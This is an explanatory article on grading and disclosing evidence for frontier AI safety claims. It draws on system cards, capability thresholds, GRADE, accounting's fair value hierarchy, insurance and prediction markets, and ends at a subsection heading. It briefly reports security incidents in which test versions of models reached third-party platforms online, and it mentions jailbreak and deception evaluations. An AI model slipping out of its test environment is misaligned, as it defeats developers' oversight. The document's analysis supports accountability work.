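# Evidence grading and disclosure standards for AI safety claims

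## Safety claims and the kinds of evidence behind them

AI safety claims are published statements that an AI system is safe enough to use, falls below some threshold of danger, or has adequate safeguards. Most come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For example, when OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in 2026, it wrote that none reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. Governments and customers act on such statements, although the developer usually holds most of the evidence needed to check them.

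*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) is the starting point for discussion of how outsiders could check safety claims. AI companies were then publishing ethics principles that were not binding and that outsiders could not compare with the companies' conduct. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments rather than mathematical proof. They pointed out that passengers trust aircraft because of the laws, norms and institutions around aviation, which no manufacturer's publicity campaign could replace. They recommended ten mechanisms, including third-party auditing, incident sharing, audit trails and precise measurement of computing power. They conceded that some important claims cannot be verified, and that verification would achieve little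 without oversight bodies to act on it. Several of the writers worked at OpenAI, which announced that it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms.

### System cards, frameworks and thresholds

Developers make most of their safety claims in system cards, the documents they publish with a model to report its tests, safeguards and risk conclusions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers refusals, deception, dangerous capabilities and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). It includes external evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research as well as OpenAI's own.

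The conclusions in a system card refer to a safety framework, the developer's written policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI first published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of twelve leading companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025.

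A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and build working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity, in many hardened critical systems, without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a high-level goal. A model meets the "High" threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

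Neither definition contains a number, so the developer must decide which results meet it. A developer can use that discretion cautiously, as OpenAI did when it treated GPT-5 as High in biology while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. It can also leave the threshold vague. In 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Mythos 5.2 did not trigger CB-2, its second biology threshold, after teams of experts wrote reports with the model's help and none scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher score would have changed it.

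### From a test score to a verdict

Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish descriptive safety claims from normative ones. "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench" is descriptive because it reports a score on one set of test questions, while "The model is safe enough to release" is normative because it makes a judgment. They count a claim as normative if a paper's abstract, conclusion or policy implications use it to support a deployment decision, or to argue that a threshold has been crossed or that safeguards are adequate. The same 94% score is therefore descriptive in a results table but becomes normative when the developer offers it as a reason to release the model.

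The verdict follows from the score only if four other premises hold. The test prompts must resemble what a real attacker would type. The grader must have identified refusals correctly. The company must release the model it tested, with the same settings. Someone must also judge that the harm from the other 6% is tolerable, which no test result can establish.

In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose identifying what a developer claims and what it tested, then checking whether the two match. Their checks include whether the test covers the relevant cases, whether it measures the intended ability and whether its results hold in other settings. They apply this procedure to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. They conclude that a high score largely supports the claim that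 a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to claims about other sciences or open-ended questions, and very little to claims of general reasoning ability.

The way refusals are scored can determine whether a model crosses a risk threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) accompanied a biology model with the same weights (the numerical parameters that determine how a model works) as GPT-6 Astra but looser limits on what it would answer. The figures appear in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% of questions correctly and refused 9.4%. The indicative threshold for High capability was 80%. Reasoning that safety training can hide ability, OpenAI computed a second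 score that counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the result to 85.0%. With this adjustment, the model passed the indicative thresholds on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept the High classification.

A hypothetical claim of the same kind is "Model X is below our threshold for helping novices make a biological weapon." This claim is normative because it places the model on the permitted side of a line. It also says that the model can't give novices that much help, so it concerns people as much as software. A test of what Model X knows is relevant to the claim only with a further assumption about what a novice could do with that knowledge.

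A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe for a stated use. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual layout as claims, arguments and evidence, where an argument is the rule that connects a piece of evidence to a claim. They discuss a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks, and they work through their own case for a government system that evaluates tenders. The format comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers build to a specification. But AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, so they would need to revise its safety case whenever new tests or uses revealed an unplanned ability.

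### Five kinds of evidence

The weakest support for the Model X claim would be bare assertion. If the developer published the claim without evidence, readers could judge it only by weighing the company's reputation against its interest in selling the model.

An internal test adds data to a safety claim. The developer's staff choose the questions, run the model and report the score, as OpenAI did for GPT-Rosalind-6. They know the model better than outsiders do and can test versions that outsiders aren't allowed to use, but they work for the company that wants to release it.

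In an external test, an outside group evaluates the developer's model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release with BioTIER, a benchmark of biology prompts sorted by risk. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a refusal rate of 66% on high-risk prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models, and a correct-response rate of 99% on safe prompts. This descriptive result and OpenAI's normative claim that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks can both be true, because refusals are only one of several safeguards, but readers still need the argument that reconciles them. Outside groups also make mistakes. Infobae reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on another SecureBio test from 61.6% to 59.2% because SecureBio had tested it with web search on and the comparison models with web search off.

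An audit with internal access gives assessors access to unreleased models, company records or staff. The confidence it can give, which some schemes express as an assurance level, depends on the audit's access, length and scope. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 and estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The commentator thezvi used this outside estimate to dispute Anthropic's decision that the model had not triggered one of the company's autonomy thresholds. That is one commentator's interpretation.

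The last kind of evidence is a record of real use. Such records avoid the artificiality of tests and can contradict their results. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported security incidents in which test versions of their models reached third-party platforms online, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). But these records contain only what somebody noticed, and a year without a known biological attack is weak evidence about a danger that would be rare in any case. Developers can also build tests from real use. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol based partly on difficult requests drawn from production. This comparison with an older model doesn't show how safe either one is.

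Evidence gathered before a release can also go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of the same benchmark on models already in use. Most models' results stayed flat between October 6 and November 5, 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to about 57%. If Model X's refusals shifted in the same way, the figures in its system card would no longer match the model customers were using.

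### Study design and checkability

These five kinds of evidence are ordered more by how much they rely on the developer's word than by strength. A careful internal experiment may reveal more about Model X than a hasty external quiz. Any piece of evidence raises two separate questions: whether the study, if run as described, could show that the claim is true, and who can check that it was run that way.

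The first question is about design. For Model X, the natural design measures uplift, the extra success people have at a harmful task when an AI system helps them. Researchers would randomly assign novices to attempt a safe stand-in for the dangerous task with either Model X or only the internet, then compare the two groups. Zhang and colleagues, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, make the same comparison with "internet-only resources", and they wrote in February 2026 that novice uplift remained unclear despite good scores on biology benchmarks. A multiple-choice test is a weaker design for this claim because no novices take part.

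The second question is who can see the prompts, data and scoring rules: the public, only vetted reviewers, or nobody outside the company. These levels of access are called disclosure tiers in schemes that rank them.

Suppose the developer of Model X runs a large randomised trial of what novices can do with the model's help, but keeps all of it secret. The design could settle the question, but outsiders cannot check for errors or tell whether the company ran the trial as described, tested the version it later released, or discarded two earlier trials with worse results. They can be no more confident in the result than they are in the company. An independent reviewer with access to the records could fix this. Now suppose the developer instead publishes a fifty-question biology quiz with every prompt and answer. Anyone can rerun it and get the same score, but readers may assume the score is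 relevant because it is reproducible, even though the quiz doesn't measure what novices can do. More disclosure would not fix that problem, which requires a different study.

### How medicine grades evidence

Medicine has an established method for rating study design, the Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation system, which Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (2008) set out in *GRADE*. It rates evidence as high, moderate, low or very low quality. High quality means further research is very unlikely to change confidence in the estimated effect, and very low quality means any estimate is very uncertain. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane reviews, applies the rating to the whole body of evidence on one outcome.

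Reviewers first rate the evidence by type of study. Randomised trials start at high, and observational studies, in which researchers observe outcomes without assigning treatments, start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five stated reasons. The right-hand column shows how each reason applies to Model X.

| Reason to rate down | What reviewers ask | A possible case for Model X |
|---|---|---|
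| Study limitations | Did flaws in the conduct of the study tilt the result? | Many participants with access to the model dropped out |
| Inconsistency | Do the studies disagree? | One trial finds no uplift and another finds a lot |
| Indirectness | Did researchers measure the outcome that matters? | They gave the model a quiz and recruited no novices |
| Imprecision | Could chance account for the result? | Each group had 20 people |
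| Reporting bias | Did anyone hold back results? | The developer ran four trials and published one |

Imprecise results are a serious problem for claims that an effect is absent. If 2 of 20 novices succeeded with Model X and 1 of 20 succeeded without it, the difference would be 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −15 to +25 points. It would be true to report "We found no significant uplift", but the result would still be compatible with a large uplift.

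Relying on indirect evidence has led to deaths in medicine. Guyatt and colleagues recount that US regulators licensed the heart drugs encainide and flecainide because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats associated with sudden death. A randomised trial later showed that the drugs increased sudden death. The regulators had relied on a substitute for the outcome they cared about, much as a developer does when it uses a knowledge test to judge weapon-making ability.

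Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if every plausible bias would have worked against the finding. The first two criteria help to show that an effect exists, so they are of little use to a developer arguing that one does not. The third can help because, as *Developing clinical practice guidelines* explains, it also covers studies that found no effect although the likely biases would have produced one. The developer of Model X could aim for such a result by having people more skilled than novices use a version with its refusals removed.

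GRADE rates the quality of evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. Only low-quality evidence links aspirin to Reye's syndrome in children with chickenpox, but paracetamol relieves pain and fever about as well, so doctors can strongly recommend it instead. OpenAI similarly took firm precautions with GPT-5 on uncertain evidence. These cases are exceptions, since panels generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 7*).

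GRADE has no separate level for expert opinion. Guyatt and colleagues hold that interpreting any evidence takes judgement, and that reports of experts' clinical experience should be labelled "very low". GRADE also has no separate scale for who can check a study. Of its five reasons for lowering a rating, reporting bias is the closest to this concern. A secret randomised trial of Model X would start at "high", and a reviewer outside the company would have no records to check for reasons to lower that rating.

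## Ranking evidence when no market price exists

Unlike GRADE, accounting has a scale for how far outsiders can check the evidence. Companies must often publish a value for things that nobody trades, such as a stake in a private business. Accounting standards therefore rank the information behind each value by whether outsiders can observe it, using a scale called the fair value hierarchy. The hierarchy appears in nearly the same words in IFRS 13, an international standard from the IFRS Foundation, and in ASC 820, the US standard, which Deloitte's *10.5 Fair Value Hierarchy* reproduces.

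### The three levels of fair value

Fair value is the price a company would receive for selling an asset, or would pay someone to take over a liability, in an orderly transaction on the date of the accounts. The company estimates it from inputs such as prices, interest rates or sales forecasts, and the standards sort these inputs into three levels.

Level 1 inputs are quoted prices for the identical asset in an active market, one with enough trading to supply prices on an ongoing basis. Shares on a large stock exchange are the usual example. A company that can get such a price must use it unadjusted, with a few exceptions, such as when major news breaks after the market closes.

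Level 2 inputs are also observable but less direct. They include the prices of similar assets, prices from markets with little trading, and interest rates.

Level 3 inputs are unobservable, meaning that they come from the company's own assumptions and not from market data. The company may start from its own records, but it must use the assumptions that buyers and sellers would make, including those about risk. If reasonably available information indicates that buyers and sellers would use a different figure, the company must adjust its own. It must also use observable inputs as far as it can.

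Because the levels apply to inputs, neither a sophisticated method nor an independent source raises the rank of a guess. In 2015 the committee that interprets the international standards concluded that the level of a price from an outside pricing service depends on what the service used to produce it. The price counts as Level 1 only if the service relied solely on unadjusted prices from an active market for the identical instrument.

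Many valuations mix inputs from different levels. The whole valuation takes the level of the lowest-ranked input that is significant to the result. Deciding which inputs are significant requires judgement. A hypothetical investment fund with $10 million of assets shows how this works.

| Holding | How the fund values it | Value | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 listed shares | Quoted price of $50 each | $5.0m | 1 |
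| A corporate bond that rarely trades | Current yields on similar bonds | $3.2m | 2 |
| 10% of a private start-up | Forecast revenue, multiplied by a ratio taken from listed rivals, less a 25% discount | $1.8m | 3 |

The fund forecasts that the start-up will earn $6 million in revenue. Listed rivals trade at four times their revenue, which would make the start-up worth $24 million and the fund's tenth worth $2.4 million. The 25% discount reduces that to $1.8 million. Anyone can look up the rivals' share prices, but the revenue forecast is the fund's own, and halving it would halve the result. The forecast is therefore significant, so the entire $1.8 million goes into Level 3. The bond would also go into Level 3 if the fund cut its value by a fifth because of a private opinion of the borrower.

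The discount comes from the day the fund bought its stake. The revenue forecast was then $5 million, so the same method gave a value of $2.0 million, but the fund paid $1.5 million. If that price was fair, IFRS 13 requires the fund to calibrate its model to reproduce it, and the 25% discount does this. Even a Level 3 valuation can therefore start from a real transaction.

Level 3 values require the most disclosure. Under IFRS 13, the fund must describe its method, give figures for the significant unobservable inputs and explain its valuation process. For assets that it revalues regularly, it must also reconcile the opening and closing balances and describe how the value would change if the inputs changed. If a reasonably possible alternative assumption would significantly change the value of a financial asset, the fund must disclose the effect. Here it would disclose the $6 million forecast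 and the 25% discount, and state that a forecast of $5 million would reduce the value of the stake to $1.5 million.

The US rules are similar. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes them, amended the disclosure requirements in 2018 (FASB (2018)). According to Deloitte's *FASB Issues Standard to Amend Required Fair Value Measurement Disclosures*, public companies must now give the range and weighted average of their significant Level 3 inputs, but nonpublic companies are exempt from that explicit requirement.

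### How investors treat Level 3 values

Researchers can use share prices to measure how much investors trust each level. Song, Thomas and Yi (2010), in *FAS 157 and the Impact of Corporate Governance Mechanisms*, compared the fair values that banks reported in the first three quarters of 2008 with the banks' share prices. If investors accept a reported figure in full, an extra dollar of assets should go with an extra dollar of share value, a coefficient of 1. The coefficients for Level 1 and Level 2 assets were close to 1, while the coefficient for Level 3 assets was lower. An extra dollar of Level 3 liabilities went with a drop of more than a dollar in share value. Both results are consistent with investors suspecting that the banks' own estimates erred in the banks' favour.

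Song and colleagues then compared banks with weak and strong corporate governance, the arrangements by which boards and others oversee managers.

| Type of asset | Coefficient at weakly governed banks | Coefficient at strongly governed banks |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| Level 2 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Level 3 | 0.06 | 0.82 |

At weakly governed banks, the Level 3 coefficient was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so share prices gave no evidence that investors put any weight on those figures. At strongly governed banks, investors credited most of the reported value, although the figures still came from the banks' own assumptions. The study covers nine months of a financial crisis, and governance may not explain the whole difference, because well-governed banks may have owned better assets.

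Goh, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Market pricing of banks' fair value assets reported under SFAS 157*, found that investors priced Level 3 assets below Level 1 and Level 2 assets between 2008 and 2011, but that the discount shrank as markets settled. *Convergence in Motion*, a meta-analysis, also reports a Level 3 discount that fades over time.

Investors may apply no general discount when they can work out a company's assumptions for themselves. Ma and Wells (2024), in *Evaluation of Fair Value Relevance and Sensitivity to Valuation Assumptions*, studied property companies, whose accounts show both the value of their buildings and the rent. Dividing rent by value gives the capitalisation rate, the main assumption in the valuation. A company that values a building with $2 million of rent at $50 million has assumed a rate of 4%. If similar buildings have a rate of 5%, the building would be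 worth only $40 million. Ma and Wells found that investors generally accepted Level 3 property values but marked them down when a company's assumptions looked optimistic. They concluded that companies need to disclose their assumptions in detail in industries where readers cannot infer them.

Banks that volunteered extra information about the reliability of their estimates received higher market prices for their Level 3 assets, according to *Voluntary Fair Value Disclosures Beyond SFAS 157's Three-Level Estimates*. Information about independent pricing was particularly important to investors. But the disclosures may not have caused the higher prices, because banks with sound estimates have more reason to disclose.

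### Safety claims in the same ranking

Applying these levels to AI safety is an analogy, since accountants designed them for things a company can sell. For the earlier hypothetical claim that Model X is below its developer's threshold for helping novices make a biological weapon, Level 2 evidence would include outside groups' tests of the released model and scores on public tests that anyone can rerun. Level 3 evidence would include unpublished trials and the developer's assumptions about what a novice could do with the model's answers.

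No evidence for an AI safety claim qualifies as Level 1, because nobody buys or sells the claim. A public benchmark score is visible to everyone, like a quoted price, but it measures only how a model did on a set of questions. A price in an active market combines what many traders know, and those traders lose money if they misjudge the asset.

A developer's share price can't substitute for the missing market price either. Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) reportedly drew orders for about six times the shares available, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. That demand reflects expected revenue, competition and many other things besides safety. Shareholders also can't lose more than they paid, so a disaster that bankrupted the company would cost them the same whether it did $1 trillion or $10 trillion of damage to other people.

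The rule about the lowest significant input would put most claims about dangerous capabilities in Level 3. The verdict on Model X draws on a public quiz score, but it also depends on the developer's assumption about novices. OpenAI took a similar step with GPT-Rosalind-6, which passed the indicative threshold only after OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers. In accounting, an adjustment that rests on the company's own assumption and significantly changes the result puts the whole measurement in Level 3, even if the company adjusted out of caution.

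If almost every important claim belongs in Level 3, the label does little to separate good claims from bad ones. Level 3's disclosure duties would be more useful. A developer that followed them would state and quantify its main assumptions and show which plausible alternatives would reverse its verdict. Readers can already check whether the verdict would change for GPT-Rosalind-6, whose score is public with and without the adjustment, but not for Anthropic's CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.2, which had no publicly known cut-off.

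The treatment of outside pricing services also applies to outside evaluators. A report that repeats figures the developer supplied is still Level 3 evidence, whatever the evaluator's reputation.

The AI Disclosures Project, co-directed by the publisher Tim O'Reilly, tried to borrow much more from accounting. *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) recounts how, after the stock market crash of 1929, an American accountants' institute drew up common principles from practices that businesses had developed over centuries. Laws then required companies to report in a standard format but left the details to accountants. O'Reilly wanted AI companies to build "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles" in the same way. They would agree on the measurements they already used to run their systems and report them regularly, and auditors with privileged access would check the reports.

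A year after its founding, the project acknowledged that it "didn't get very far initially" because it had struggled to find a standard language for such a new technology. It then turned to the monitoring records that companies already keep and to technical protocols that could have disclosure built in. A ranking of safety claims would face the same difficulty. Banks all report their assets in a common currency, but OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's CB-2 are different thresholds set by different companies, with no standard way to convert one into the other.

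### When nothing settles the claim

Selling an asset tests the estimate of its value. If the fund sells its start-up stake for $1.2 million, everyone learns that its $1.8 million estimate was 50% too high. After a few dozen such sales, investors can tell whether the fund habitually overestimates. A sale may be years away, and some owners never sell, but the fund's managers know that their estimates could be tested.

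A claim about a rare catastrophe has no purchase price to start from and may never be decisively tested. Suppose the developer of Model X states that the model has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. If the true chance is exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99%. If it is 1 in 100, the probability is still about 90%, so ten such years barely help to distinguish an accurate estimate from one that is wrong by a factor of ten. An observer with no other evidence would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the chance was below 1 in 1,000, but developers replace their models within months.

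A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but it would come too late, and people might still dispute how much the model had contributed. Claims about common events are easier to check. If a developer states that its filter blocks 99% of known jailbreaks, a tester can check this within days. Testing can therefore check claims about routine failures much as a sale checks an asset's valuation, but such checks become unavailable as the harm becomes rarer and larger.

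Insurance, catastrophe bonds, bounties and prediction markets could partly substitute for the missing price. In each, someone stands to lose money by misjudging a risk.

### Insurance premiums and exclusions

An insurance premium reflects the claims that an insurer expects to pay. Suppose a developer pays $2 million a year for $100 million of cover, and half of the premium goes to the insurer's costs and profit, leaving $1 million for claims. If the only possible claim is for the full $100 million, the premium implies a 1% chance of a claim each year.

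That figure depends on details outsiders rarely know. If costs and profit took 80% of the premium, the implied chance would be 0.4%. If smaller claims were possible, the same $1 million could represent a 10% chance of a $10 million loss.

Insurers also charge for uncertainty. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, use a standard formula for the value of a risky investment:

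RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the average return, σ(X) is the standard deviation (how widely returns vary), and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. For an insurer, a 1% chance of paying $100 million has an average cost of $1 million and a standard deviation of about $10 million. Leaving administrative costs aside, an insurer with a λ of 0.1 would need a premium of about $2 million to break even. An insurer with a λ of 0.2 would need about the same premium if the chance were only about 0.5%, so the premium alone doesn't show whether it is high because the model is dangerous or because the insurer is averse to risk.

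Losses above a policy's limit have no effect on the premium. Suppose the limit is $100 million, and one model has a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 million of damage while another has a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion. The insurer could charge the same premium for both, even though the expected damage is $1 million a year from the first model and $1 billion a year from the second.

The insurance limits available in 2026 were small compared with the possible losses. The reinsurer Munich Re offered up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Specialist insurers told the newspaper that the largest AI companies were accumulating potential legal liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. A $50 million policy would cover 0.5% of a $10 billion loss. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer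 Testudo, said that the biggest developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sold it.

Anthropic described the same shortage in its IPO filing, warning that any single insurer, and potentially the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The filing also disclosed uncapped indemnities and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that the company's insurance did not fully cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. A developer that gives one without a cap risks its own money on its product, but the promise is worth no more than the company's assets, and its price is hidden in the price of the product.

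Many insurers avoid the risk by adding exclusions, which remove AI losses from ordinary business policies. In August, Jergler (2026) described growing interest in them in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. By November they were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*. Bloomberg Law cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026. An insurer that used one form nationwide could account for dozens of these filings, so the total does not show how many insurers or customers the exclusions affect.

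An insurer that excludes a risk doesn't want to cover it at the policy's existing price, but doesn't necessarily consider the risk high. The insurer may be unable to estimate the risk, or may want to sell separate cover for it. National Law Review compares AI with cyberattacks, which older policies covered without mentioning them. Insurers responded by adding exclusions, and a dedicated cyber insurance market developed afterwards.

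Separate AI insurance policies also have gaps. Bloomberg Law reports that some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems whose workings the customer can't explain. The premium for such a policy reflects only the narrower risk that the contract covers.

Liability insurance premiums also reflect what courts might order a company to pay, which can be very different from the harm it causes. If a new law shielded developers from lawsuits, their premiums would fall although their models were no safer. Premiums leave out harm to people who can't identify the model responsible or can't afford to sue. A premium can be informative evidence about the risk of a routine error by a named product. For the claim about Model X, it is at best an estimate of a small, legally defined part of the possible losses.

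### Catastrophe bonds, bounties and prediction markets

A catastrophe bond passes an insurer's largest risks to investors, who lend money at high interest and lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. If a one-year bond pays 3 percentage points more than a safe loan, and investors lose everything if the disaster happens, they break even at a yearly chance of just under 3%. They will want a reward for taking the risk, so their estimate of the chance is probably lower.

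Investors could trade such bonds, and the price would move as they learned more, while an insurance premium usually stays fixed until renewal. Tomei and colleagues wrote in 2025 that society-wide AI incidents might prompt such a market. They treated it as a future possibility, so their proposal provides no past prices to compare with developers' claims.

The wording of the trigger would be critical. Some bonds pay out on a measurable event, such as an earthquake of a given strength, instead of on actual losses. An AI bond might pay out if a cloud service failed for 24 hours. It would pay nothing if a shorter failure caused enormous damage, or if a model helped someone make a weapon without causing an outage. This mismatch between trigger and loss is called basis risk. Tomei and colleagues cite the example of the CrowdStrike incident, in which a faulty software update crashed computers around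 the world. The size of the bond also caps the losses its price can reflect, as an insurance limit does.

A bounty is a reward that a company offers to anyone who finds a fault, such as a security flaw in software (a bug bounty) or a working jailbreak (a jailbreak bounty). The developer is the only buyer, and researchers decide whether the search is worth their time. For a researcher who values an hour of work at $100, a $50,000 reward justifies up to 500 hours if success is certain, but only 100 hours if the chance of success is 20%.

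An unclaimed bounty is evidence that a fault is expensive to find, provided that skilled people looked for it. To weigh this evidence, a reader needs to know how many people took part, how long they worked, what access they had and how many claims the developer rejected. The developer holds those records, sets the reward and decides who has earned it, so readers have to take its word, much as they do with an internal test.

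Even a well-run bounty puts a price only on breaking a safeguard and doesn't measure the harm that follows. It also provides little evidence about attackers who would spend more than the reward. An unclaimed $50,000 bounty is some reassurance about hobbyists but almost none about a government with a budget of millions.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 7 cents, traders collectively put the chance at roughly 7%. Anyone the market admits can trade, including people with no connection to the developer, and every listed question has a public price and trading volume. With enough trading, the contract itself would have a Level 1 price. A prediction market is therefore the closest of the four to the missing price, though traders would be pricing a question as worded, not the developer's whole claim.

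The method suits questions with quick answers, such as whether anybody will publish a working jailbreak for Model X by June. It works poorly for rare catastrophes, partly because traders gain too little from correcting small errors. Suppose a contract on a catastrophe within a year trades at 1 cent, and a well-informed trader is sure that the true chance is 0.1%. She can bet against it by paying 99 cents for a contract that pays $1 if nothing happens. Her expected profit is 0.9 cents, a return of about 0.9%. If a savings account pays 4%, she won't make the trade unless the market pays interest on her stake, so the price may stay at ten times the true chance.

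Extreme events also cause prices to understate risk, because a trader has little use for winnings from a disaster that closes the exchange or leaves nobody to pay. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance but winners would collect in only half of such cases, a $1 contract is worth 1 cent, and its price understates the danger by half. Bloomberg Law similarly observes that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI harms civilisation as a whole. All four instruments work best for losses that leave courts, banks and insurers able to operate.

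### Could audits make the risk insurable?

Supporters of external audits argue that missing information causes much of the pricing problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists insurers among the groups that need a reliable way to verify a developer's safeguards, and proposes audits with access to non-public records. It also calls on governments to settle insurers' pending requests to exclude AI risks, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI.

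Verified information could change premiums. Suppose half of all developers have a 0.5% yearly chance of a $100 million loss, the other half have a 1.5% chance, and the insurer can't tell them apart. If half of each premium goes to costs and profit, the insurer would charge everyone $2 million, and careful developers might decide the cover was poor value. If they stopped buying, only the riskier companies would remain, and the insurer would have to raise its price. An audit that separated the two groups would let it charge $1 million and $3 million. Each developer would then have a financial reason to be careful, and if the companies disclosed their premiums, the difference would be public evidence about safety.

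Insurance has influenced behaviour in this way elsewhere. Tomei and colleagues describe owners of commercial buildings who fitted new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates, and cyber insurers that lowered premiums for companies with good security or refused to cover those without it. They also expect insurance to reduce developers' incentive to understate risks.

Insurers often price AI policies by running simulations to see how frequently a system makes mistakes, which Hindustan Times describes as a de facto audit. They also ask applicants for evaluation results and model cards (documents that describe a model and its tests). In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), the insurance lawyer David Halbreich discusses how such statements can become warranties, which allow an insurer to deny a claim if they prove untrue. A developer that exaggerated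 its safeguards could then lose its cover when it needed it. This risk might also lead a cautious developer to disclose as little as possible.

The main objection is that insurers lack loss histories for AI. A car insurer can estimate next year's accidents from the records of millions of drivers. An AI auditor can confirm that a safeguard exists and works as described, but the insurer still needs to know how often such safeguards fail and what each failure costs. Bloomberg Law names limited loss history and the speed of technical change as sources of uncertainty for underwriters. An insurer that spent five years collecting claims would mostly have data on models that were no longer in use. Better incident records would help insurers estimate common losses but would contain few or no catastrophes.

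Simulations can replace some of the missing history. If a model makes 30 errors in 10,000 simulated transactions, an insurer can start from an error rate of 0.3%. But a simulation contains only the situations its designers thought of, and a catastrophe may depend on one they missed.

Insurers face a further difficulty because many businesses build their products on the same few models. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $1 million each, and every customer has a 1% yearly chance of a full loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will seldom see more than 20. If all the customers use one model and the losses come from a single flaw that affects them all, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing that year and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The average yearly cost is $10 million in both cases, but only a very large insurer could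 survive the $1 billion loss. An audit might make the flaw less likely, but if the flaw did occur, all the claims would still arrive at once.

Audits are therefore most useful to insurers that cover frequent, limited losses, such as a faulty answer that costs a customer money. They are much less useful for the catastrophic risks that capability thresholds address. Some people in the industry want the US government to cover AI liabilities that are too large for private insurers. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policy interventions to build an American AI insurance market. Government cover for the largest losses could make ordinary policies easier to sell. But premiums would then reflect only the losses that private insurers still covered, and the catastrophic part of the risk would still have no market price.

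## Proposed schemes for ranking disclosure

Since 2025, several researchers have proposed disclosure rules for AI safety claims. Under one proposal, a developer that won't show its evidence to any outsider would have to make a weaker claim. This is stricter than accounting rules, which let a company rely on its own assumptions as long as it discloses them in detail.

### Public, controlled and restricted evidence

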